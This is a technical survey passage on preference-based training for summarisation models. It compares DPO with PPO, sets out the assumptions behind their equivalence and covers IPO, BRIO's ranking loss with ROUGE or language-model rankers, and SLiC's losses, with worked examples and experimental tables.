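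The weight σ(−βh) is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected summary is better than the preferred one. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 if the preferred summary's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the other's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 points lower. Pairs that the policy has already learned therefore have little further effect. A mislabelled pair that conflicts with the rest of the data keeps a large weight, which matters on TL;DR because the labels are noisy.

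The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, DPO becomes unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred summary and lowers that of the other at a constant rate. When Rafailov and colleagues tried it on TL;DR, the policy filled its summaries with the word "when", repeated dozens of times. They attribute this to the unrestricted lowering of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the policy can always reduce its loss by making the worse summary less probable. DPO's weight reduces this effect as h grows, but it limits only the gap between the two summaries, so the probability of the preferred one can still fall.

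### DPO and PPO from the same starting model

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on TL;DR, starting both from the same SFT version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used the human comparisons from 2020, which were largely off-policy for DPO, and ran PPO in TRLX, an open-source library. A third policy, Preferred-FT, learned only to imitate the preferred summary in each pair.

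GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit posters' own, seeing the two in random order. The comparison covered different settings of the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities.

DPO's win rate was about 61% at temperature 0. PPO also did best at temperature 0, with 57%. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's was much more stable. Preferred-FT did not improve much on the SFT model, so the benefit came from learning the contrast between the two summaries in each pair rather than from seeing better examples.

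Twenty-five volunteers, most of them Stanford students, then compared summaries from several policies with those of PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and the concise prompt also asked GPT-4 to penalise irrelevant detail.

| Summary compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Preferred by people | By GPT-4, concise prompt | By GPT-4, simple prompt |
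|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

The human result for DPO comes from 272 judgements of 150 pairs, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 percentage points. People's preference for DPO was therefore probably real but could be very small. GPT-4 preferred PPO with the simple prompt and DPO with the concise one. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to people's, and because GPT-4 had favoured longer and more repetitive summaries under the simple prompt. This choice is reasonable, but it shows that a 4-point lead can depend on the prompt's wording. Agreement on individual pairs was modest, as people agreed with each other on 65% of the DPO pairs and with GPT-4 on 67% of them under the concise prompt.

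Rafailov and colleagues also gave both policies news articles from CNN/DailyMail without training them on news. They had GPT-4 compare the summaries with the news sites' own highlights, using the concise prompt with "forum post" changed to "news article".

| Policy | Win rate, temperature 0 | Win rate, temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

DPO's summaries got worse by less than PPO's when the models were tested on news articles instead of Reddit posts, even though PPO had also trained on additional Reddit posts that had no human preference labels. Summaries from both methods still lost to the articles' highlights in most comparisons.

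The PPO baseline may have been weak. It came from a single implementation, and people chose the plain SFT model's summaries over PPO's 43% of the time, which suggests that PPO had improved only moderately on its starting point. There is similar evidence from a separate experiment, in which Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Since the two methods have the same objective and PPO had a perfect reward in that test, its shortfall must come from the optimisation.

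On TL;DR, DPO also reached a higher maximum win rate than a baseline that does not use PPO: best-of-N sampling from the SFT model, with a reward model learned from the same preferences. DPO may have had room to improve, because the researchers set β to 0.5 for summarisation and did not meaningfully tune it.

DPO soon became popular because it is easier to implement and uses less computing power. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert considers the choice among DPO's many variants far less important than the starting model and the data.

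### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and PPO have the same target policy, but whether training reaches it depends on the preferences, the data and the model.

DPO and PPO can have the same best policy even when human preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that this holds whenever some reward function fits the preferences best. For example, people might prefer summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. DPO and PPO would then both aim for the policy that suits the same imperfect scores. The proof does not apply when no best-fitting reward function exists, as happens when people always prefer one summary to another.

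Gaps in the data are a bigger problem for DPO. Its loss depends only on the summaries in the preference pairs, so it may not determine how much probability the others receive. For example, a reference model might give summaries A, B and C equal probability, while the comparisons cover only A and B. A policy that gives the three 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40 then has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, because A is five times as probable as B in both. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.16 for the first policy and 0.84 for the second. PPO would sample C from the second policy, score it and apply the KL penalty, whereas DPO trains only on A and B.

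*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) generalises this. DPO is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the reference model gives enough probability to every summary that any policy might favour. Online training against a reward model needs this coverage only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. Without full coverage, a DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be infinite. Lambert's description of β as explicitly setting the distance from the reference model is therefore true of π*, but not of every policy with a low DPO loss.

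Song and colleagues add a KL penalty, calculated on fresh samples from the policy, to the DPO loss. On TL;DR, this hybrid had a higher GPT-4 win rate and a lower KL divergence than DPO. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose an offline alternative that trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours outputs on which they agree. They prove guarantees for a simplified setting in which every output has its own adjustable probability, and these guarantees require the data to cover only one policy instead of all policies.

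The derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over summaries. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible summaries, so changing the probability of one summary also changes others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how this can go wrong even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. In their example, outputs A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

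$$\pi(A),\ \pi(B),\ \pi(C) \;\propto\; e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1$$

At θ = 0, outputs A, B and C are equally likely and the average reward is 1. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and people usually prefer A, so DPO increases θ. This makes B, the best output, less probable, and at θ = 0.5 the average reward has dropped to 0.88. Training directly on the average reward would lower θ instead. DPO finds the implicit reward that best fits the pairs in the dataset, weighted by how often each one occurs, so the mix of comparisons can determine which outputs become less probable.

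The analysis covers small movements away from the reference model, and a one-parameter policy is an extreme case. It does not show how often this problem occurs in language models, but it may explain why Huang and colleagues found DPO's implicit reward less accurate than a reward model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, question the equivalence for another reason. The formula for π* implies that

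$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model strongly favours the worse summary, the reward may not be enough to reverse the order. Suppose the log-ratio under the reference model is −5, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5. The log-ratio under the best policy is then −3, so the worse summary is still about 20 times as probable as the better one. DPO's loss can fall throughout training without correcting the order, and its gradient weakens as h grows.

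Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and PPO then have fundamentally different objectives. But they accept that the best policy for the penalised reward gives the worse summary a higher probability in these cases, and with enough Bradley-Terry labels DPO's loss is lowest at that same policy. Their argument is stronger as a warning about what a low loss means. It also matters less when the summaries differ in length, since longer texts tend to have lower log-probabilities. A policy may give a good 45-token summary a lower probability than a poor 25-token one just because the good summary is longer.

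### IPO and one-sided preferences

If every judge prefers summary A to summary B, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite gap in reward. The best policy then gives B a probability of zero, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that small samples make this common. Even if only 80% of people would prefer A, a single label makes the preference look unanimous, and most pairs in the TL;DR data have just one label. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling as h increases, so only early stopping or conflicting evidence from other pairs will stop h from growing. PPO is partly protected because reward models usually underfit their data and give finite scores.

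The researchers trace the problem to how both methods value a win. They define a family of objectives:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here μ is the policy that produced the summaries in the dataset, and Ψ is a function that never decreases. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)), gives the same best policy as DPO and PPO. Log-odds rise steeply near certainty, so raising a win probability from 0.990 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to Ψ, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only 0.41.

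Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself, Ψ(p) = p. The quantity that replaces the reward then lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. Following the same steps as in the DPO derivation, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues arrive at a squared loss:

$$L_{IPO} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\Big[\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The factor of one half appears because each pair counts in both orders. The target for h is 1/β in the order the judge chose and 0 in the reverse order, so the average squared error is lowest halfway between them, at 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 this combined target is 5, and reaching it makes the ratio of the preferred summary's probability to the other's about 148 times what it was under the reference model. With β = 0.5 the target is 1 and the ratio is about 2.7 times what it was. IPO also lowers h if it exceeds the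 target.

For a pair that the policy can adjust without affecting any others, the two losses reach their minimum at these values of βh:

| Share of labels favouring the same summary | βh under DPO | βh under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | no minimum | 0.50 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on small problems without a language model. In one, the dataset had one comparison for each pair of three options. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 updates, DPO had put all the probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference distribution as β increased. In another test, one option never won a comparison, and DPO drove its probability to zero. These experiments confirm the mechanism, but they do not show that IPO writes better summaries.

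When each pair has one label, IPO sets the same target for a slight preference as for an overwhelming one. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that this strengthens the training signal for pairs that are nearly equal and weakens it for pairs with a clear winner. IPO also measures h from the reference model, as DPO does, so it can leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens even at zero loss if the reference model's log-ratio is below −1/(2β). At β = 0.5, for example, IPO would leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference model's log-ratio for it is below −1.

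IPO constrains the ratio between the two summaries' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that neither IPO nor DPO keeps each summary's probability close to its value under the reference model. Both summaries in a pair can therefore become much less probable while h stays at its target value.

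## BRIO: ranking candidates by a metric

In BRIO, Liu and colleagues rank a set of candidate summaries for each document with an automatic metric, then train the model so that its probabilities put the candidates in the same order. The method needs neither a reward model nor a reference model. DPO and IPO instead train a policy to favour the better summary more strongly than the reference model did, which can still leave the worse summary more probable.

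### From candidates to a loss

Liu and colleagues started from fine-tuned versions of two pretrained models, BART (about 400 million parameters) for CNN/DailyMail and PEGASUS (about 568 million) for XSum. Each model generates 16 candidate summaries per article using diverse beam search, which splits the beams into groups and penalises each group for repeating the choices of earlier ones. The candidates therefore differ more in wording and quality than those from ordinary beam search, which tends to return near-copies of a single summary.

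The researchers score each candidate with ROUGE against the reference summary and number them from y₁, the best, to y₁₆, the worst. The model's own score for a candidate is its sequence log-probability divided by a power of its length:

$$f(y) = \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

The division offsets the lower total log-probabilities of long summaries. Setting α to 1 gives the average log-probability per token. Liu and colleagues took α from each model's usual beam search settings, which gave 0.6 on XSum and 2 on CNN/DailyMail. A value of 2 favours long summaries. For example, if every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 40-token summary scores −0.0125 and a 60-token one scores −0.0083.

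The ranking loss adds up a penalty for every pair of candidates, 120 pairs in all:

$$L_{rank} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\,\delta\big)$$

This kind of penalty, called a hinge, is zero once the better candidate's score exceeds the worse one's by the required margin, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The margin is δ times the difference in rank, so y₁ must beat y₂ by δ and y₁₆ by 15δ. Two neighbours in the ranking therefore get the same margin whether their ROUGE scores are 0.1 or 10 points apart. SLiC uses the same margin for every pair, and its paper compares the two losses experimentally.

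Suppose the reference is "The council approved the bridge" and the model has written three candidates:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | Rank | f(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the new bridge" | 0.91 | 1 | −0.9 |
| "The council rejected the bridge" | 0.80 | 2 | −1.2 |
| "Councillors backed the crossing" | 0.22 | 3 | −0.7 |

With δ = 0.1, the first two candidates already meet their margin. The third scores too high against both, which adds 0.4 and 0.6 to the loss. BRIO trains the model to follow the metric's ranking even when that ranking is wrong, so training will make the fair paraphrase less probable and the false summary more probable.

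The hinge's gradient on a pair's scores is constant until the pair meets its margin and zero after that, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks gradually as the pair's implicit rewards move apart. The hinge gives no extra weight to a pair that began in the wrong order, but the loss cannot reach zero until the order is right.

### Why the model still needs cross-entropy

A model trained with the ranking loss alone can no longer write summaries. Liu and colleagues explain that generation depends on accurate predictions for each token, whereas the ranking loss applies only to whole candidates. Like DPO's loss, the ranking loss depends only on differences between summaries' scores, so all 16 candidates can become less probable while their order improves. The lost probability goes to other texts, which the model can then generate. The model can also satisfy a margin by making one token in the worse candidate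 extremely improbable, without learning sensible probabilities for the rest.

Liu and colleagues therefore keep the cross-entropy loss on the reference summary and add the ranking loss with a weight γ:

$$L_{BRIO} = L_{CE} + \gamma\, L_{rank}$$

The cross-entropy term gives the model a target at every position and keeps at least one good summary probable. *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment* (2025) applies BRIO's loss to translating sentences into logic and keeps the cross-entropy term for the same reason.

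The ranking-only model is still useful as a judge. It can score candidates from the original BART and pick one, which gives the last row of this table:

| γ | ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 |
| Ranking loss only, choosing among BART's candidates | 47.28 |

The best weight, γ = 100, favours the ranking loss less than it seems to. On CNN/DailyMail δ was 0.001, so if all 16 candidates had equal scores, the ranking loss would be 0.68 before weighting, while the cross-entropy sums the losses of every token in the reference. At γ = 1,000, the model does worse at generating summaries than the ranking-only model does at judging candidates.

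### Gains in ROUGE

BRIO raised ROUGE-1 on all three datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. The third was a collection of *New York Times* articles with archival abstracts.

| Dataset | Starting model | Ranking-only model as judge | BRIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.29 | 47.28 | 47.78 |
| XSum | 47.46 | 48.13 | 49.07 |
| New York Times | 55.78 | 55.98 | 57.75 |

The results on CNN/DailyMail and XSum were the best published at the time. Each comparison uses the same architecture and dataset, but the BRIO model is trained for longer. The baseline is the starting model with no further cross-entropy training, so some of the gain could in principle come from the extra updates. They probably don't explain most of it, because the results improve steadily as γ rises to 100. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using the BRIO Training Paradigm* (2023), by another group, reports a smaller gain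 from BART on CNN/DailyMail, to 46.40, after a single pass over the data with a different optimiser.

Widening the beam tests more directly whether more probable summaries now tend to have higher ROUGE scores. A wider search finds more probable summaries, which helps only if they are also better.

| Beam width | BART, ROUGE-1 | BRIO, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
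| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

BART loses 1.5 points as the beam widens from 4 to 100, while BRIO gains about half a point. BRIO's ranking is still far from accurate. When Liu and colleagues had each model rank 16 of its own candidates, the average rank correlation with ROUGE-1 was 0.05 for BART and 0.18 for BRIO, where 1 means identical order. Telling the best candidate from the worst is much easier, and BRIO did so correctly about 80% of the time.

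In a second round, Liu and colleagues generated new candidates from the trained model and trained it on those as well, which raised ROUGE-1 from 47.78 to 48.01. They tested this result for significance only against BART, so the small gain over the first round may be noise.

The method also works with little data. With 100 training articles from CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 45.81. On XSum, it took 1,000 articles to raise the score from 47.46 to 47.95. Both results are averages of three runs. The article counts understate the data used, because the researchers chose the training settings with another 1,000 articles.

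To check that BRIO was not just exploiting flaws in ROUGE, the researchers instead ranked the candidates by BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations of words to compare their meanings.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 44.29 | 27.38 |
| BRIO, candidates ranked by ROUGE | 47.78 | 32.11 |
| BRIO, candidates ranked by BERTScore | 47.53 | 32.59 |

Training on either metric improved scores on both, so the model had learned more than the quirks of one formula. But both metrics compare a summary with the same reference, so neither corrects for a poor reference.

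Some of what BRIO learned would help readers. Of the 11,490 reference summaries in the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 contain the phrase "click here", left over from links on the news sites. BART wrote it in 96 summaries and BRIO in none, probably because candidates containing the phrase rarely scored well. BRIO also copied less from the articles. About 24% of its two-word sequences did not appear in the article, compared with 9% for BART and 49% for the references.

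### What readers preferred

Liu and colleagues measured these gains with automatic metrics. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked people to compare BRIO with two models that follow written instructions, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and T0. T0 had been trained on many tasks, including these news datasets. They used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, which were too recent to be in the usual datasets. Three participants read the summaries of each article and chose the best and the worst, based on what they would want to see when browsing the web.

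| Articles | Vote | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Best | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN | Worst | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| BBC | Best | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC | Worst | 56% | 29% | 15% |

The figures are majority votes, and participants could choose more than one summary. Their tastes varied a good deal. The three participants unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and BRIO received at least one vote on more than 60% of the CNN articles.

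The ROUGE scores gave a very different ranking. On 500 older XSum articles, BRIO had a ROUGE-1 of 49.66 and GPT-3 had 28.78. On CNN articles the scores were 38.49 and 31.86. BRIO had learned to reproduce a style of summary that most participants liked less than GPT-3's.

BRIO's problems on the BBC articles came largely from its training dataset, XSum. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the reference summary and the rest as the document, so a model trained on it never sees a complete article. Given complete articles, BRIO wrote very poor summaries about 30% of the time. Goyal and colleagues replaced these with better candidates from the beam or removed the article's first sentence and generated a new summary, but participants still often complained of misleading or incorrect information.

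This experiment does not isolate the effect of BRIO's loss, because GPT-3 had over 300 times as many parameters, different training data and longer summaries (about 68 words to BRIO's 58 on CNN). A fairer test would compare BRIO with the model it started from, which Goyal and colleagues did only with automatic metrics. On XSum, BRIO scored lower than PEGASUS on four of five measures of factual accuracy. This may be a reason to be wary of ranking by ROUGE, but the same measures failed to match people's preferences between the other models.

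Seeing the reference summary can change which summary annotators prefer. In one example from *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), BRIO's summary of a football report described a collision between a player and a goalkeeper, while GPT-3's explained that the player had to leave the match with a possible concussion. Annotators who did not see the reference rated GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33. Those who compared the summaries with the reference preferred BRIO's, which scored 0.77 for including the reference's facts, against 0.33 for GPT-3's.

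BRIO also transfers poorly to genres it wasn't trained on. For *GUMSum* (2023), a collection of summaries from many genres, people judged how well each summary could substitute for the original text. They gave 79% of BRIO's summaries the harshest rating, while most of GPT-3's got a milder one.

### Ranking with a language model

BRIO's loss works with any ranking, so researchers can replace ROUGE without changing the rest of the method. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) used language models to write new reference summaries and to rank the candidates. They fine-tuned BART on about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5, had it write eight candidates for each of 100 to 1,000 further articles, and trained it on the rankings. For comparison, they trained a second BART with cross-entropy alone on more model-written summaries, at about the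 same cost in language model queries. They also simplified the loss by dropping length normalisation and requiring the better of two candidates to be at least 2(j − i) times as probable as the other.

The simpler ranking signal, GPTScore, is the average log-probability per token that a large language model gives to a candidate summary. After BART was trained on rankings for only 100 articles, its summaries had an average GPTScore of −0.318, compared with −0.420 after cross-entropy training and −0.271 for GPT-3's own summaries. ROUGE-1 against GPT-3's summaries was lower after ranking training (56.2) than after cross-entropy training (59.5), so the ranking-trained model's summaries were closer to GPT-3's in GPTScore but shared less of their wording.

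The other signal, GPTRank, comes from asking a language model to explain its view of the candidates and then rank them. Liu, Shi and colleagues themselves judged the resulting summaries on 50 articles, with no fixed order within pairs. BART trained on GPT-4's rankings beat BART trained only on GPT-4's summaries 33 times and lost 11 times, with 6 ties. This is the best evidence from human judgments that BRIO's loss improves on imitation. A second comparison used summaries by Llama 2, an open model, and ranked candidates by how much of their content matched. BRIO won 28 to 19 with 3 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

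Crowd workers did not confirm the advantage. On 100 articles, they judged the BRIO-trained model at least as good as GPT-3.5 in 39 cases and the imitation-trained model in 41. They did not compare the two models directly, and agreement was very low among both the crowd workers and the researchers, who agreed with one another only 55% of the time. Better references seem to have mattered more than the loss. In the researchers' judgements, the original BART matched or beat GPT-3.5 on 4% of articles, compared with 36% after it was trained to imitate GPT-4 and 50% after it learned from GPT-4's rankings.

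Language models were also unreliable judges. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 changed its choice 51% of the time. It preferred the Llama-based BRIO model to GPT-3.5, while the researchers slightly preferred GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from a BART model trained on its rankings to the summaries it wrote itself. Liu, Shi and colleagues advise against relying on language models alone to compare systems of similar quality.

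### Ranking by agreement between candidates

Two later methods keep BRIO's loss but rank each candidate by how much it has in common with the others. *BRIDO* (2025) does so because the reference summaries in its experiments contained many invented details. When a language model graded the summaries, the references came last, and BRIO beat its starting models by only a small margin. A detail invented in one candidate is unlikely to appear in the rest, so ranking by agreement should lower that candidate's rank. Candidates that share a mistake with most of the others would still rank well.

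*SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) measures agreement fact by fact. GPT-4o-mini splits each candidate into short statements, and a clustering algorithm groups statements with the same meaning. Each statement's score is the size of its group. A candidate's score is the sum of its statements' scores, divided by the square root of its length so that longer summaries are not automatically ranked higher.

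SCURank was designed to give a more stable signal than GPTRank. In the SCURank paper's tests, when GPT-4o-mini ranked the same candidates repeatedly in a fixed order, the average correlation between runs was 0.77. With the candidates shuffled, it fell to 0.17. SCURank, which ignores the order, had a correlation of 0.66.

Wang and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 articles from each dataset, with summaries by nine language models. For CNN/DailyMail they also used an earlier set with candidates from a single model. They measured ROUGE-1 against new, human-written references for just over 50 articles per dataset:

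| Ranking signal | CNN/DailyMail, one model's candidates | CNN/DailyMail, nine models | XSum, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 42.3 | 43.8 | 45.3 |
| ROUGE | 43.3 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| GPTRank | 43.0 | 43.8 | 44.2 |
| SCURank | 44.3 | 44.8 | 45.4 |

With candidates from nine models, ranking by ROUGE scored lower than no ranking, although it raised ROUGE-L on XSum by a point. Even SCURank beat cross-entropy alone by only 0.1 points on XSum. Scores varied by up to 1.7 points between runs, so most of these differences are uncertain. Ranking by ROUGE may have scored lower because all nine models write good summaries, which ROUGE is poor at telling apart. In a separate test on 30 XSum articles, people preferred the SCURank-trained model in 40% of cases and the GPTRank-trained one in 20%. They did not compare either with a model trained on cross-entropy alone.

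### A partial comparison with DPO

*Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (Liu, Ding and Henao, 2026) applies BRIO's loss to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It ranks candidates by completeness and conciseness as measured by FineSurE, an evaluator built on a language model. In place of cross-entropy, it adds one loss that rewards high-scoring summaries and another that steers the model towards more complete or more concise ones on request.

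They compare the result with SummLLaMA, a Llama model that *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) trained with DPO. The table gives the median rank correlation between each model's probabilities and the FineSurE scores:

| Model | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 0.00 |
| SummLLaMA (DPO) | 0.04 |
| Llama, ranking loss only | 0.07 |
| Llama, all three losses | 0.15 |

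All four correlations are weak, and the ranking loss alone does only slightly better than DPO. When asked for a balanced summary, the model trained with all three losses matched SummLLaMA on overall quality and came closer to an even balance, while SummLLaMA's summaries tended to be too concise.

The two models started from different versions of Llama, and only Liu, Ding and Henao trained theirs to follow requests for completeness or conciseness. They also added newly generated summaries to the candidates during training, and FineSurE supplied both the training scores and the main evaluation. The results therefore do not show whether BRIO's loss or DPO's works better on the same model and data. There also seems to be no controlled comparison of BRIO with PPO.

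## SLiC and SLiC-HF: a margin between better and worse summaries

Like BRIO, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains a fine-tuned model to rank its own candidate summaries by similarity to the reference summary. Its standard form requires the same margin between the better and worse summary in every pair. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and compared BRIO's ranking loss with three alternatives. A year later, an overlapping group adapted SLiC to human preferences as SLiC-HF.

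### Similarity measured inside the model

BRIO normally measures similarity with ROUGE, which researchers also use to evaluate the trained model. To avoid training directly on the evaluation metric, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compare the summaries using the model's hidden states, the vectors its decoder computes at each token.

For each token in the candidate, they find the most similar token in the reference and average these similarities to get a precision P₁. Doing the same from the reference's side gives a recall R₁. They repeat this for spans of 2, 4 and 8 tokens and add up the results:

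$$s(y, y^*; x) = \sum_{n \in \{1,2,4,8\}} \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

BERTScore works similarly, but it compares single tokens and uses a separate model that processes only the two summaries. The decoder's hidden states also depend on the document, and using them adds little computation. Like ROUGE, the score cannot correct for a poor reference.

### Four losses and two regularisers

Write ℓ(y) for the sequence log-probability of a candidate, and y⁺ and y⁻ for two candidates of which y⁺ is more similar to the reference. The four losses are

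$$\begin{aligned}
L_{pair} &= \max\big(0,\; \delta - \ell(y^+) + \ell(y^-)\big) \\
L_{margin} &= \max\big(0,\; \delta\,[s(y^+) - s(y^-)] - \ell(y^+) + \ell(y^-)\big) \\
L_{list} &= \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \delta\,(j-i) - \ell(y_i) + \ell(y_j)\big) \\
L_{reward} &= -\sum_i s(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j \pi(y_j \mid x)}
\end{aligned}$$

The first three losses differ in how large a gap they require. Suppose three candidates have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The pairwise rank loss requires a gap of δ between any two of them. The margin loss requires 0.1δ between the first and second, 0.6δ between the second and third, and 0.7δ between the first and third. The list-wise loss, which comes from BRIO, requires δ, δ and 2δ for the same pairs, in that order.

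The expected-reward loss rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1 and maximises their probability-weighted average similarity score, without a margin. This is close to PPO's aim but restricted to a fixed set of summaries.

SLiC adds one of two regularisers to keep the model near its starting point. The first is cross-entropy on the reference summary, as in BRIO. The second is the KL divergence between the model in training and the original fine-tuned model, computed at each token of the reference summary. PPO instead averages its KL penalty over summaries that the policy generates. SLiC's KL term can therefore stay small even when the model's generated summaries change a lot.

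### How much the choice of loss matters

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues tested the losses on a PEGASUS model of about the same size as BRIO's on XSum. Besides CNN/DailyMail and XSum, they used RedditTIFU, a set of informal Reddit stories with summaries by their posters, and SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues that linguists had summarised. Their combined score takes the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on each dataset and averages it over the four. The table shows ROUGE-1 on each dataset and the relative gain in the combined score:

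| Loss | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | RedditTIFU | SAMSum | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 44.74 | 47.23 | 26.84 | 53.67 | – |
| Pairwise rank | 46.73 | 48.11 | 30.34 | 55.19 | 4.27% |
| Margin | 46.11 | 47.62 | 30.84 | 54.58 | 3.63% |
| List-wise (BRIO) | 46.62 | 47.93 | 30.87 | 54.56 | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | 46.49 | 47.77 | 30.99 | 54.42 | 3.47% |

All four losses clearly improve on fine-tuning alone, but the best and worst are only 0.8 percentage points apart, or about a quarter of a point on the combined score. The pairwise loss did worst on RedditTIFU, and about four fifths of its lead over the list-wise loss comes from SAMSum, which has only 818 validation examples.

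The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each of the four losses, along with δ for the three that have a margin. Some separate tuning is necessary because a δ that suits one formula would be far too large or small for another. However, the experiment therefore compares each loss together with its tuned settings, and the expected-reward loss had one fewer setting to tune.

Results for the expected-reward loss suggest how much these choices matter. The loss was also tested in three other parts of the ablation, with the same listed settings except possibly the learning rate, and its gains there were 3.20%, 3.70% and 3.96%. The spread between these gains is nearly as wide as the gap between the best and worst losses, and the highest gain is larger than those of both the margin and list-wise losses.

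The ablation therefore gives only weak evidence that the pairwise loss improves quality. It isn't a full test of BRIO either, because the list-wise loss here uses total log-probabilities without BRIO's length normalisation. A better argument for the pairwise loss is its simplicity, since it needs only two candidates in memory at a time and only their order, which is also what a human preference label provides.

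Other choices mattered as much as the loss or more:

| Choice | Alternatives and their combined gains |
|---|---|
| Similarity score | ROUGE 3.26%, hidden states 3.20%, token embeddings 1.64% |
| Regulariser | KL divergence 4.09%, cross-entropy 4.06%, none 3.48% |
| How to generate candidates | Beam search 3.70%, nucleus sampling 3.51%, diverse beam search 3.26% |
| How to choose the starting checkpoint | Perplexity 4.93%, ROUGE 3.96% |

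Hidden-state similarity did as well as ROUGE even though ROUGE was the test. Token embeddings, which represent a token in the same way wherever it occurs, did much worse, so the context matters. (Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens at each step, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts the reference summaries.)

About 85% of the gain remained when the researchers removed the regulariser, whereas BRIO's model could no longer write summaries when trained with only the ranking loss. The two groups used different ranking losses, candidates and training settings, and neither isolated the cause of the difference, so BRIO's result does not show that every ranking loss needs a cross-entropy term.

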